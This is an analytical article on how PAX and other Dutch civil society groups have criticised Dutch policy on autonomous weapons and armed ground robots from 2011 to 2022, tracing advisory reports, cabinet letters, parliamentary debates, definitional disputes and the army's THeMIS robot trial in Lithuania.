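# Criticism by PAX and other Dutch civil society groups of Dutch armed robots and autonomous weapons policy

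## PAX and the first Dutch policy on autonomous weapons, 2011 to 2016

PAX, a peace organisation in Utrecht, has pressed Dutch governments since 2011 for binding limits on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Dutch ministers agree with PAX that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but the two sides disagree about what that requires. The dispute now also covers armed ground robots, which the Dutch army took to Lithuania for a trial in 2022. An armed robot is not necessarily autonomous, since a soldier can steer and fire it from a distance.

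PAX first wrote about autonomous weapons in 2011, according to its web page *Killer Robots*. In April 2013 PAX founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with Human Rights Watch and other organisations. Ten years later the coalition had more than 170 members in 66 countries, according to PAX's *Policy brief autonome wapens* (2023).

PAX objects to autonomous weapons on ethical, legal and security grounds. It holds that people should not leave life-and-death decisions to machines. It argues that weapons without meaningful human control cannot comply with the law of war, and that it is unclear who would be responsible for violations. It also expects these weapons to make war easier to start, set off an arms race and spread to many users.

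### The basic terms

PAX's policy paper *Stop Killer Robots* (June 2015) distinguishes autonomous weapons from remotely controlled ones. The operator of an armed drone, however far away, chooses the target and decides whether to strike. An autonomous weapon makes these choices itself. PAX wanted a ban on autonomous weapons but not on armed drones, and it did not ask for a debate about unarmed robots.

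Specialists classify weapons by the human's role in "the loop", the decisions to select and attack a target. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon strikes only what a person has chosen, as many guided missiles do. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon picks individual targets while a person supervises and can step in. The Dutch forces have two systems that can work this way: the Goalkeeper, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and the Patriot air defence missile. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can stop the attack once the weapon is activated. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that circles over a set area until it finds an enemy radar.

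All of this happens within a much longer process, the targeting cycle, which NATO divides into six phases: setting objectives, choosing and ranking targets, matching weapons to them, the commander's decision, planning and carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Most of the Dutch dispute is about whether to require meaningful human control over each attack or over the cycle as a whole. The British organisation Article 36, the concept's main advocate, demands it over each attack.

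States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They decide by consensus, so a few states can block a decision. In the Dutch House of Representatives, members can propose motions asking the government to act, which carry political weight but are not legally binding. In November 2013, House member Bram van Ojik used a motion to ask for a moratorium on fully autonomous robot weapons, as UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns had urged. The defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, thought it was too early for a moratorium and assured the House that the Netherlands always kept a "man in the loop".

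### PAX's case in 2015

PAX gave most weight to ethics in its June 2015 paper. It argued that outsourcing the decision to kill means outsourcing morality, and that this harms the dignity of the people under attack, the soldiers, and the public in whose name the soldiers fight. Supporters of autonomy sometimes argue that a robot feels no hatred or desire for revenge. PAX answered that it feels no compassion either. PAX would oppose these weapons even if they could one day comply with the law of war.

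PAX based its legal argument on the rules that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. It argued that soldiers have to judge proportionality repeatedly during an operation, so programmers cannot settle it in advance. Limits on area and time would not solve this, PAX argued, because refugees can walk into a place that was empty when the weapon was deployed. On security, PAX feared that fewer soldiers dying would mean less public pressure against going to war.

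PAX asked the government to press in the CCW for a formal Group of Governmental Experts, and then for negotiations on a protocol banning the weapons. It also wanted the Netherlands to adopt a national moratorium and a policy with criteria for meaningful human control.

### The advice and the cabinet's response

Hennis-Plasschaert and the foreign minister, Bert Koenders, had meanwhile sought advice from two official bodies, the AIV on international affairs and the CAVV on international law. Their joint committee heard four experts, including Miriam Struyk of PAX. The two bodies completed their report, *Autonome wapensystemen*, in October 2015.

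The advisers defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once people have decided to deploy it, independently selects and attacks targets with pre-programmed characteristics, in an attack that people can no longer stop. This definition covers only weapons with a human out of the loop. But the advisers also described a "wider loop" covering the whole targeting cycle, in which people still set the objective, the type of target, the area and the duration. In their view, the weapon merely carries out rules set by people, who have meaningful control if they decide on good information, are properly trained and use a well-tested weapon.

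A *fully* autonomous weapon would put people "beyond the wider loop". It might learn, rewrite its own rules, or run the entire cycle, starting with the choice of military goal. No such weapon existed, and the advisers could not see why a state would want one.

So a weapon like the Harpy counted as autonomous and could be acceptable, while nothing fell into the unacceptable category. In a first reaction that November, PAX (2015) wrote of "the loop as loophole" and complained that the committee had defined the problem away.

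The advisers argued that a fighter pilot often fires at an aircraft without ever seeing it, trusting the instruments, and that no crew can react fast enough to some incoming missiles. They thought lawful use would usually be possible at sea, under water, in the air and in thinly populated areas, but problematic in many other settings for at least ten years. They noted that even Heyns saw limits on area and time as one possible way to define meaningful human control. They opposed a moratorium because so much of the technology is civilian that nobody could say exactly what a moratorium would cover, and because only five states supported a moratorium or ban. They recommended reviewing the issue again after five years.

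Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016) gave the cabinet's response on 4 March in *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*. They accepted each of the eleven recommendations or described it as existing policy. They rejected fully autonomous weapons in advance, saw no need for new rules, and agreed that a moratorium was not feasible.

### PAX's reply and the ministers' answers

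A month later, PAX published *Killer robots*, a brief whose subtitle translates as "the cabinet does not see the problem". It mainly complained that ministers had adopted the advice without any reservation and had given too little attention to the ethical objections. The ministers had indeed adopted the advice without reservation. Opposition parties soon took up much of the brief. The Socialist Party (SP), the liberal D66 and the green party GroenLinks were among the parties that sent written questions on 22 April, and the ministers replied on 30 May. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016) prints the questions and replies.

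PAX found waiting five years to review the policy far too passive. It cited an open letter in which more than 3,000 robotics and AI researchers said such weapons were years away, not decades. D66 asked for an earlier review and for the criteria the cabinet would use. The ministers then said the review would take place "after five years, or earlier if needed", which partly met PAX's objection. They gave no criteria beyond a promise to consider all relevant angles.

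PAX called the definition of the wider loop so broad as to be meaningless, an objection it repeated in later years. It asked who would set the limits on a weapon's use. It wanted to know whether a weapon could search for targets in one street, one city or a whole country, whether it could do so for an hour or a month, and whether it could target everyone in uniform or all men over 16. It also asked what would happen if an enemy tank drove into a populated area, or soldiers surrendered, after the weapon had been launched.

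D66 cited PAX when it asked the ministers about fast-changing situations. They replied that a commander must weigh beforehand whether there are enough safeguards, and should not use the weapon if there are not. They added that very few scenarios would qualify, given the state of the technology. This conceded a good deal in practice, but the ministers did not change their position on the principle. When the SP asked whether human control at the moment of selection and attack was crucial, they said it was not, since weapons that select and attack targets themselves already existed. They also said no when D66 asked whether a person must always be able to intervene during use.

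These replies are hard to reconcile with the "man in the loop" of 2013, unless Hennis-Plasschaert already meant the wider loop then. Even the Labour Party (PvdA), which was in the cabinet, asked whether the definition was too loose. The SP asked where meaningful control ends and requested an example if possible. The ministers replied that no exact boundary exists because every situation differs, which left PAX's questions about the street, the month and the surrendering soldier unanswered. GroenLinks obtained one commitment, that *every* attack must be under meaningful human control, but the ministers did not explain how a decision taken before launch would still amount to control over a weapon's second or third attack.

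Both PAX and the ministers also claimed more support from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) than it had given. PAX accused the ministers of ignoring ICRC advice to keep human control over selection and attack. The ministers quoted the ICRC as finding it "unclear" whether control at earlier stages could be enough, which leaves the matter open. They also corrected their own statement from March that the ICRC shared their view that a moratorium was not feasible. The Netherlands Red Cross had since told them that the ICRC had said nothing about feasibility.

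**Spread and international security.** PAX accused the cabinet of denying the danger that dictators or terrorists might get these weapons, or that they might be used against the Netherlands. "Denying" is too strong, because the March letter did warn that Dutch forces might face autonomous weapons, including in the hands of non-state opponents. The AIV/CAVV had also discussed "flash wars", in which algorithms on opposing sides trigger each other, and had found too little research to judge how autonomous weapons affect the threshold for violence. Still, the ministers treated proliferation as something to defend against, not as a reason for restraint. When the SP asked whether they shared its fear of a lower threshold, they didn't answer the question, and said instead that there have always been new weapons and that what matters is whether the law allows them.

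Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check whether a new weapon is lawful. The cabinet relied heavily on these reviews. PAX objected that most states do not carry them out, that landmines and cluster munitions had passed them, and that they leave out ethics. The ministers largely conceded the facts. They had no full picture of which countries hold reviews, and they confirmed that types of landmine and cluster munition that are now banned had once passed. They argued that a review tests whether a weapon can be used lawfully, and that states later banned these weapons mainly because of how certain countries had used them. This is a fair account of what a review does, but it also supports PAX's view that the cabinet relied on reviews too heavily. The ministers kept their policy and continued to press other states for openness. They also repeated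 a promise from March to tell parliament, when buying weapons with autonomous functions, that a legal committee had reviewed them. GroenLinks had wanted a debate on the principle before any purchase, but the ministers responded with a description of the procurement procedure.

D66 asked whether it is ethically justifiable for people to die without the direct involvement of another human being. The ministers replied that ethical questions are "not problematic" as long as there is meaningful human control, because a person has made a considered decision to deploy the weapon and remains liable. They added that "not problematic" does not mean "always good" and called for great restraint. They also welcomed a public debate, preferably one that also covered self-driving cars, health care and banking.

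This ethical answer is adequate only if one accepts the cabinet's definition, which counts control in the wider loop as meaningful. PAX objected that a decision taken so early is not a human decision to kill a particular person. The ministers reasoned about liability in the same way, arguing that meaningful control in the wider loop leaves no liability gap. When D66 asked about war crimes that result from a technical fault or a programming error, they replied that existing law suffices and that thorough testing is necessary. They never engaged with the argument about dignity, the objection PAX cared about most.

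The SP and GroenLinks asked the cabinet to reconsider its position on a ban. It declined, on the grounds that restrictions would probably not work and would harm civilian technology. GroenLinks objected that feasibility should not decide whether a moratorium is desirable, and that chemical weapons also rely on civilian technology. The ministers replied that chemical weapons need equipment and materials, while autonomy is largely software, which is much harder to keep under export control. Their reply explains why a ban would be difficult to enforce, but not why it would be undesirable.

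PAX got part of what it had asked for in Geneva. The Netherlands argued for the Group of Governmental Experts, and nearly all states at the April 2016 meeting backed it. But the Dutch government wanted the group to discuss rather than negotiate, while most campaigners and twelve states wanted new restrictions.

That November the MP Rik Grashoff proposed a motion, *Motie van het lid Grashoff* (2016), asking the government to seek a mandate for negotiations on "restrictions" on the production and use of autonomous weapons. Five days later his amended motion, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Grashoff* (2016), replaced "restrictions" with the milder *beheersing*, roughly "control" or "management". The cabinet did not seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons until 2022.

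## The dispute over definitions and a treaty, 2017 to June 2022

After 2016, PAX documented what the arms and technology industries were building. It proposed a treaty in 2021, and in June 2022 the Dutch government announced it would work for an international ban on fully autonomous weapons. Much of the argument during these years was about definitions, because they determine which weapons a rule would cover.

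### Research on weapons and companies

*Where to draw the line* (Slijper, 2017), a survey for PAX, called a weapon "automated" when a person keeps meaningful control over selecting and attacking targets, and "autonomous" when nobody does. This made autonomous weapons unacceptable by definition. The AIV and CAVV had held in 2015 that people could have meaningful control over an autonomous weapon, so part of the disagreement was over what "autonomous" meant.

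Slijper's examples included armed ground robots such as the American Gladiator, a six-wheeled vehicle with machine-gun mounts. It had a control unit for an operator, but Slijper quoted a description of it as upgradable to semi-autonomous and then fully autonomous operation. PAX feared that the human role would shrink with each new version. The survey is weaker evidence of how far that role had already shrunk, because Slijper often relied on manufacturers' descriptions, while warning that some were inaccurate, and drew no conclusions about how much control each weapon left to people.

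Two years later PAX examined fifty technology companies in twelve countries, working on technologies that included ground robots. Its staff members Daan Kayser and Alice Beck summarised the results in Clingendael Spectator's *Don't Be Evil* (2019). PAX ranked 21 of the companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, as "high concern". A company was ranked this way if it had relevant technology, did military work and had not promised to stay out of autonomous weapons, whether or not it was building such weapons. Seven companies had made a clear promise. PAX wanted the others to do the same, and to back it up with ethics reviews and contract clauses.

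### The Koopmans motion and the scientists' letter

In an April 2019 motion, the House member Koopmans, of the conservative-liberal VVD, and members of seven other parties asked the government to press, with like-minded countries, for a treaty or other binding rules on "new potential weapons of mass destruction". The House adopted it almost unanimously. PAX later cited the motion as a call for binding rules on new weapon technologies in general, which is somewhat broader than its text. The motion applied to autonomous weapons only if one saw them as potential weapons of mass destruction.

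In its replies, the cabinet did little to carry out the motion. The D66 member Belhaj later collected these replies in *Initiatiefnota van het lid Belhaj over Autonome Wapensystemen* (2021). In September 2019 the cabinet opposed new rules written only with possible future weapons in mind. It argued that existing law applied to new technologies too, that extra rules could hold back useful developments, and that the technologies were too diverse for one treaty. In October 2020 it repeated this position but acknowledged that circumstances had changed in five years.

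That December, more than 170 Dutch scientists in AI and robotics sent the government an open letter asking for a ban on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, which is narrower than a ban on all autonomous weapons. PAX was moving towards the same position.

### PAX's proposed treaty

PAX's policy brief *Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is* ("Why a treaty on autonomous weapons is necessary") is in a file from June 2023, but PAX evidently wrote it in 2021, since it refers to a CCW conference at the end of that year as upcoming.

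The treaty would cover every weapon in which sensor processing, rather than a person, determines the specific target, place and time of an attack. It would ban weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control, such as one that changes its own critical settings through machine learning during a mission. It would also ban all autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate the rest. In support of the ban on weapons that target people, PAX repeated its argument about dignity and added that it is unethical to reduce a human being to zeros and ones.

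For the remaining weapons, PAX proposed three kinds of control measure:

- **Decision-making:** users understand the weapon and the surroundings, and have enough time for a considered decision.
- **Technology:** the weapon is predictable and reliable, gives its operator usable information and, where appropriate, lets a person intervene after activation.
- **Operation:** there are limits on the types of target, the area, how long the weapon stays active, and the time between a person's legal assessment and the use of force.

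PAX thought that none of these was enough alone and that the right combination would depend on the situation, such as whether a weapon was used at sea or in a city. In 2015 it had argued that limits on area and time would not solve the legal problem, but it now counted them among the means of control. It also accepted that decisions made early in the targeting cycle, or even when a weapon was being designed, could contribute to control.

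But PAX still rejected the targeting cycle as the standard. The cabinet's policy required human control somewhere in the cycle but did not specify what people must control. PAX argued that they must control the effects of the attack on the target and its surroundings. Users must be able to foresee these effects and judge whether they meet legal and ethical standards. For example, a commander who approves a type of target and an area has taken part in the cycle, but may have little idea who will be near the target when the weapon fires.

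PAX wanted this in a new treaty because the law of war does not spell out how much human control it requires, and because that law regulates the use of weapons in war, not their development and spread in peacetime. A treaty could also add verification and export controls. PAX pointed to the chemical weapons treaty as a model for controlling military uses without unnecessarily restricting civilian ones. It did not answer the ministers' 2016 objection that software is much harder to control than chemicals.

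If CCW members failed to agree, PAX wanted the Netherlands to start another process with like-minded countries, as states had done for landmines and cluster munitions. PAX argued that a strong treaty would influence even countries that didn't join, while waiting for everyone to agree might produce a very weak treaty or none.

In the brief, PAX also objected to both Dutch definitions. Following the 2015 advice, the cabinet called a weapon autonomous only if people could no longer intervene to stop the attack. PAX wanted to drop this condition, because the ability to intervene is one possible way to keep control. It preferred the definition of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention.

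The Dutch government described a *fully* autonomous weapon as one that learns and writes its own rules. PAX found this description too extreme, since no country or army would want such a weapon. The government therefore gave up little by rejecting it, and could still allow other weapons that PAX found just as undesirable.

### One robot under two definitions

In a hypothetical example, a small tracked robot with a heavy machine gun guards a road against enemy vehicles. Its software recognises vehicles, and the army can run the robot in three modes.

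| Mode | Dutch definition | Red Cross definition |
|---|---|---|
| An operator chooses the target and fires | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| The robot chooses and fires unless an operator stops it | Not autonomous, because a person can still stop the attack | Autonomous, because the attack needs no human action |
| The robot chooses and fires with no link to an operator | Autonomous | Autonomous |

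The definitions differ only on the supervised robot, which fires unless someone stops it. The Dutch definition's wording about stopping the attack excludes this robot, even if the operator has only two seconds and a blurred picture to decide. If the enemy jams the radio link during a mission, the robot carries on without supervision unless its makers have programmed it to hold fire. PAX's approach would cover the robot from the start and treat the stop button as a safeguard only to the extent that it worked.

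A treaty on "autonomous weapons" that used the Dutch definition would not cover the supervised robot. The law of war still applied to the robot, and ministers had promised in 2016 that every attack would be under meaningful human control.

The Red Cross definition does not ban anything by itself either. It includes the Goalkeeper when it fires automatically, but PAX's treaty would presumably let the navy keep the gun, since it shoots at missiles and its users can foresee the effects. The treaty would also allow the robot with no link to attack vehicles if its users could foresee the effects. It would ban both that robot and the supervised one if their software targeted soldiers on foot.

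The Red Cross definition refers to what a weapon *can* do, so a robot that offers all three modes arguably counts as autonomous even while an operator is firing it.

### Belhaj's paper and the debate of December 2021

In a 2021 paper, Salima Belhaj put much of PAX's case to parliament. She proposed a treaty that would guarantee meaningful human control and ban fully autonomous weapons, and she opposed spending Dutch, EU or NATO money on developing them. She wanted the government to list the steps in the targeting cycle that a person must perform, and to press other countries to put weapon reviews into national law. She also proposed that Dutch autonomous weapons carry data recorders, and that the letters informing the House about military missions discuss any partially autonomous weapons involved.

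Belhaj cited PAX's company ranking and used the Red Cross definition. Some of Belhaj's sentences, including those on landmines and on leaving the CCW if it fails, match PAX's brief almost word for word. This suggests close contact but doesn't show who wrote them first.

Belhaj drew the line differently from PAX. She called a weapon fully autonomous if people cannot use it with meaningful control, for instance because they cannot limit it in time or space. In written answers to the House, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, Belhaj (2021) applied this definition to the SGR-A1, a South Korean guard robot with a machine gun that stands on the border with North Korea. She did not consider it a fully autonomous weapon even in autonomous mode, though it worried her more than the Goalkeeper. PAX's proposal would ban the use of that mode against people. Belhaj thought autonomous weapons that target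 people needed more discussion.

The House debated the paper on 13 December 2021, the day a CCW review conference opened in Geneva. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2021) shows that members disagreed. Van Wijngaarden of the VVD thought a separate treaty unnecessary and wanted the Netherlands to side with its NATO allies rather than with Pakistan and Zimbabwe. He added that a fully autonomous weapon might be the only defence against a hypersonic missile. Belhaj answered that Germany, Belgium and Norway also wanted to combine regulation with bans. Boswijk of the Christian Democratic CDA doubted that a treaty would achieve much if the producers stayed out, as they had with cluster munitions.

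The defence minister, Henk Kamp, argued that existing law already forbade fully autonomous weapons. He would support a treaty if states first agreed on definitions and then found a gap in the law, but after eight years of talks they had not agreed on definitions. Van Ginneken of D66 thought this was the wrong order, since negotiators could settle definitions along the way. PAX had noted in its brief that negotiators often settle them only at the end. Under Kamp's approach, any state could block a treaty by blocking agreement on definitions.

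Kamp, too, confused the definitions. He said that a Harpy is under meaningful human control if it requests a person's permission before striking a radar, and *fully* autonomous if it decides alone. Yet under the 2015 advice, a Harpy that decides alone was merely autonomous and could be acceptable. An exchange between Boswijk and Kamp (2021), *Vragen van het lid Boswijk (CDA) aan de Minister van Defensie*, had confirmed three days earlier that the policy still rested largely on that advice. By Kamp's account, the ground robot with no link would also be fully autonomous, and the cabinet would have to reject it.

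Van Ginneken, Belhaj and two members of other parties proposed a motion asking the government to argue at the conference for a protocol or treaty against fully autonomous weapons. Kamp advised the House to reject it. Van Wijngaarden and four others proposed a motion asking the cabinet to work closely with NATO allies on legal positions and military research, and to develop terms such as "meaningful human control" with them. Kamp left this motion to the House's judgement, but noted that the United States disagreed with several allies, including the Netherlands. The motion fitted poorly with PAX's plan for a group of willing states to go ahead, because it tied the Dutch position to allies that did not want a treaty. In a separate motion, *Motie van het lid Van Wijngaarden c.s*, Van Wijngaarden (2021) asked the cabinet to take no new positions until it had responded to the latest advice from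 the AIV and CAVV.

### The new advice

The AIV/CAVV had completed that advice ten days before the debate. They described their explicit call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons as the main difference from their 2015 advice. The advisers thought existing law already ruled out such weapons, because the weapons cannot themselves apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. They wanted a CCW protocol to make this explicit.

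The advisers now distinguished fully from partially autonomous weapons mainly by whether people have any control over the selection and attack of individual targets. This moved the boundary closer to where PAX wanted it. But the advisers still also described fully autonomous weapons as ones that learn their own rules, so PAX's complaint that the definition was extreme still partly applied.

They defined meaningful human control in more detail than in 2015. They wanted it built in at every stage from design to use, and they wanted the people who decide on an attack to have at least a basic understanding of the information and the setting. At the same time, they advised the Netherlands to invest in partially autonomous weapons, which they considered necessary for its security. They attributed their new position to the growth in development and investment since 2015, the speed of the technology,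 the risk of misuse and the influence of private companies. They also noted growing public concern about the lack of clear rules.

### The cabinet's response of June 2022

On 17 June 2022 the foreign and defence ministers, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), responded to the ten recommendations.

| Recommendation | Response |
|---|---|
| 1. Pay more attention to autonomous weapons | Accepted |
| 2. Work for a ban on fully autonomous weapons | Accepted in full, for example through a CCW protocol |
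| 3. Do more for international rules on partially autonomous weapons | Accepted |
| 4. Urge other states to review new weapons | Partly accepted; no compulsory publication or national legislation |
| 5. Keep meaningful human control as the basis for rules | Accepted, without a fixed definition |
| 6. Work with allies on development, export control and investment screening | Largely accepted, with a warning against full dependence on an ally for certain technologies |
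| 7. Promote common standards in NATO | Accepted |
| 8. Require explainable AI | Accepted; models and data must always be traceable and explainable |
| 9. Make agreements with companies and scientists | Accepted |
| 10. Update the advice in time | Accepted, at the next "key moment" |

The ministers attached conditions to the ban. The definition had to be narrow enough to exclude the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, but broad enough to have some effect. The states developing these weapons had to join. Dutch forces had to remain free to study fully autonomous weapons that an enemy might use. The ministers wanted to ban weapons that cannot be used in line with international law, but did not say which weapons those were.

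They accepted the advisers' criteria for meaningful human control as a good basis for regulation. These included the type of target, the duration, the area and the interaction between people and machine. They still gave no fixed definition, repeating the 2016 argument that every situation differs. They also promised to explore the advisers' idea of strict state liability, under which a state pays for damage even if it was not at fault.

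The government's position now overlapped with much of PAX's proposal. It wanted to ban some autonomous weapons and set obligations for the others, and the criteria it accepted largely matched PAX's operational measures. But the ministers described the aim as preserving human judgement, and did not adopt PAX's test of control over effects. They noted that states had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and did not adopt the Red Cross definition. They also did not propose a general ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

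The largest difference was over where to negotiate. Hoekstra and Ollongren acknowledged that some states and civil society organisations wanted to leave the CCW, but doubted that a treaty without the major military powers could work. Kamp had told the House six months earlier that Russia, China, India and the United States did not want a treaty. The government stayed in the CCW, which decides by consensus, so its new goal depended on the agreement of those four countries.

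The ministers presented the change as a response to the AIV/CAVV advice. They mentioned regular consultations with civil society organisations, but did not name PAX. PAX's influence is easiest to trace through Belhaj. Kamp had promised to consider Belhaj's paper and the Red Cross's call for binding rules when forming the new position.

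## The army's armed ground robots and the debate of October 2022

The treaty PAX proposed in 2021 would not cover remotely controlled weapons, but PAX had other objections to them. By then the army was training with a machine gun on a remotely controlled ground robot. In the autumn of 2022, soldiers tried out four such robots in Lithuania while House members and ministers debated autonomous weapons in The Hague.

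### PAX's symposium on remote warfare

On 26 February 2021 PAX held an online symposium called "De Oorlog van Morgen" ("The War of Tomorrow"). In its announcement, *Online symposium*, PAX asked whether drones and robots would lower the threshold for using force, and what risks Dutch soldiers would face once other countries and armed groups had them. The speakers included Lieutenant Colonel Martijn Hädicke, who commanded the army's robotics unit, and Wim Zwijnenburg, who led PAX's work on humanitarian disarmament.

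According to the trade magazine Computable, Hädicke expected the armed forces to use remotely controlled systems in operations within five years. These would mainly be drones, since other robots needed more development. He argued that falling behind in the digital arms race leads to defeat and therefore casualties. Robots could keep soldiers out of danger, and an army with 9,000 vacancies had to do more with the people it had. Hädicke stressed that the systems had to pass strict tests and comply with Dutch law. The army would consider any future use of autonomous systems case by case, because destroying a Russian tank in the desert is very different from attacking a terrorist in a crowded market.

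Zwijnenburg granted that drones are fairly cheap and good at dirty work, but objected that they lower the threshold for violence because the side using them runs hardly any risk. He said that the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia in Nagorno-Karabakh would never have broken out without drones. That is a strong claim, since the two sides had already fought a long war over the same area before either had armed drones. The weaker claim that drones made an attack more attractive is easier to defend.

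Lauren Gould, a conflict researcher at Utrecht University, added that drones carry little political risk because they create the illusion that a country is not really at war. Democratic control also weakens if the public learns little about the damage. Gould cited Raqqa and Mosul, two cities that the coalition against Islamic State devastated while its own troops stayed safe. Hädicke asked what the alternative to drones would have been, and Gould had no answer.

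All the participants, including Hädicke, rejected weapons without meaningful human control. Zwijnenburg's and Gould's objections concern a government's decision to fight, so they would apply even to a weapon that a person fully controls, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not resolve them.

PAX and the army's robotics specialists already knew each other. Daan Kayser of PAX and Hädicke both sat on the sounding board for *The Military Applicability of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a study by the think tank The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. Hädicke and Frank Slijper of PAX also spoke on separate panels at a symposium in Utrecht on 8 June, apparently in 2022. The army was already experimenting when the lawyer Jessica Dorsey argued there, according to Utrecht University's research programme Intimacies of Remote Warfare, that guidelines should be set before the weapons were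 developed and deployed.

### The trial in Lithuania

The army had set up its robotics unit in 2018. In May 2019 the unit received two THeMIS vehicles, tracked robots made by the Estonian company Milrem Robotics. That September it took both to a live-fire exercise in the Austrian mountains, one carrying a .50 calibre machine gun and the other supplies. It was the first time a Dutch unit had trained with an armed, remotely operated robot, according to Dutch Defence Press' *Robotica en Autonome Systemen*. Dutch Defence Press also reported that the British and German armies looked first at transport, while the Dutch were testing every use of ground robots, especially reconnaissance and combat.

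On 12 September 2022 the army sent four armed THeMIS vehicles to Lithuania with its 13th Light Brigade. The Ministry of Defence announced this on 14 October. Stronell (2022), in *Royal Netherlands Army commences armed robot trials in first among Western militaries*, reported the details for the defence publisher Janes. Seventeen soldiers, two Bushmaster vehicles and a Fennek went with the robots. The soldiers' task was to work out how a platoon should fight with them. The group was separate from the Dutch contribution to NATO's force in Lithuania and would go home if NATO mobilised that force.

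Lieutenant Colonel Sjoerd Mevissen, by then the unit's commander, called the setting "semi-operational" because the Russians were watching and listening nearby. He knew of no earlier Western trial like it. Task & Purpose's *NATO countries are getting serious about sending armed robots into battle* questioned whether it was the first, since the US Army had used armed robotic vehicles in an experiment in Germany that June.

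The available evidence indicates that soldiers aimed and fired the guns. Each robot had a .50 calibre machine gun on a remote weapon station, a mount that lets an operator aim and shoot from a distance. When the army ordered four more THeMIS vehicles in 2020, Hädicke described their weapon as one "operated by a soldier".

How the soldiers drove the vehicles is less clear. An operator can steer a THeMIS while watching it directly or through its cameras, but it can also follow a person or drive a programmed route. Force India's *Milrem Robotics and FN Herstal Demonstrate Intelligent Combat UGV at Eurosatory* (2022) described the manufacturer's optional "intelligent functions" as a way for the vehicle to move autonomously. The accounts of the trial do not specify whether the Dutch robots used such functions. Using them to follow a soldier would not mean that the robots chose whom to shoot.

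In *Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, Rademaker and Mevissen (2022) adapted the six levels of automation for self-driving cars to military tasks. At level 0 an operator does everything, and at level 5 the machine performs the whole task in all conditions. A THeMIS is at level 0 if a soldier steers it and fires its gun. If it follows a soldier while an operator works the gun, it would probably be at level 1, where the machine assists with part of the task.

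Some of the press coverage suggested more autonomy than this. Vice wrote of "killer ground robots", and IFLScience ran a headline about "killer robots". Campaigners use "killer robots" for weapons that choose their own targets, so readers could easily have concluded that the Dutch robots did too. Vice did not make that claim, which would have contradicted what is known about the weapons.

Janes, Task & Purpose and Vice did not quote PAX or any other Dutch civil society group, and it is unclear whether any such group commented on the trial elsewhere. PAX's general case against autonomous weapons was not a response to the trial and does not apply directly to a gun that a soldier fires. Zwijnenburg's argument about the threshold for violence could apply, but he had made it about drones a year and a half earlier.

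The trial is more relevant to PAX's older fear that the human role would shrink with each new version of a weapon. HCSS described a plan to develop artificial intelligence in-house to move from remotely controlled to more autonomous systems, with a focus on combat functions. It acknowledged that starting with logistics would be less controversial, but argued that the state's monopoly on force also gives it a responsibility to do careful research in this area. The plan supports PAX's expectation that autonomy would increase. It does not show that the army intended to let robots choose targets, because "more autonomous" could also mean better at driving or at spotting an enemy.

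### The committee debate of 5 October 2022

The foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, and the defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, met a House committee on 5 October to discuss the cabinet's June decision to seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Four members took part, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022). Nobody mentioned the Lithuania trial, which had begun three weeks earlier. The ministry had not yet announced it, although Dutch Defence Press had reported the plan to take the robots there.

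Jasper van Dijk of the SP, who also spoke for the PvdA, opened with an article in that day's *de Volkskrant* by Daan Kayser and Jip van Dort of PAX. They wrote that armies were making weapons more and more autonomous, and that governments had to set limits quickly while they still could. Van Dijk endorsed the article in full. He also recommended a book by Van Dort, who had been a policy adviser for the SP before joining PAX.

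Van Dijk asked for a treaty that would ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones. If Russia or another country blocked it in the CCW, he wanted the Netherlands to pursue it outside the CCW, possibly with Belgium, Switzerland, Brazil and Mexico. He also backed the Red Cross's position that autonomous weapons should never target people. Salima Belhaj of D66 also wanted a parallel process with willing countries, because years of talks in the CCW had produced nothing. She compared the current understanding of meaningful human control to guesswork and asked whether the armed forces should wait to use autonomous weapons until they had worked out the concept and put it into practice.

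#### The case for moving with NATO

Derk Boswijk of the CDA did not rule out a treaty, but would sign one only together with NATO. He asked how ethical it was to renounce autonomous weapons if that left the country vulnerable, or to send soldiers to do what a machine could do. He recalled that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles had collapsed after one party stopped complying. He thought that if the same happened with autonomous weapons, the countries that had complied could be in serious danger. He also doubted that the Netherlands could set the standard when China was ahead.

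Boswijk suggested allowing certain autonomous weapons for air defence at fixed sites and on ships, because no human crew can fight off a large swarm of drones. He could imagine different rules for weapons that can drive around. Armed ground robots would fall into this group if they gained autonomy.

Peter Valstar of the VVD went further and asked the cabinet to promise that it would take no position in the CCW without broad support in NATO. He also did not want it to endorse a ban before consulting the House and making clear which weapons the ban would cover. His concerns included underwater drones that might one day protect cables and pipelines, and defences against hypersonic missiles. He thought it would be wrong to ban weapons out of supposed moral superiority and then expect the Americans to use them to protect the Netherlands. He said any agreement had to include checks that opponents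 would accept. He also asked what had become of Van Wijngaarden's motion on close cooperation with NATO allies, which the House had adopted after the debate of December 2021.

Belhaj and Van Dijk answered that countries had banned landmines and cluster munitions without waiting for everyone to join. Belhaj added that governments can put pressure on countries that stay out, for instance through sanctions and trade agreements. This weakens the claim that a treaty without the major powers is useless, but it doesn't remove Valstar's worry, because giving up a weapon that may be needed to stop a missile is riskier than giving up one that an army can replace.

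#### Hoekstra's replies

Hoekstra praised the contribution of PAX and the Red Cross and said that the cabinet had the same goal. The cabinet had chosen to work through the UN and the CCW because he thought a ban would work only if nearly every country joined and countries could check each other's compliance. He acknowledged that this would be difficult. He hoped that the war in Ukraine might push countries to negotiate, but said there was no guarantee that it would.

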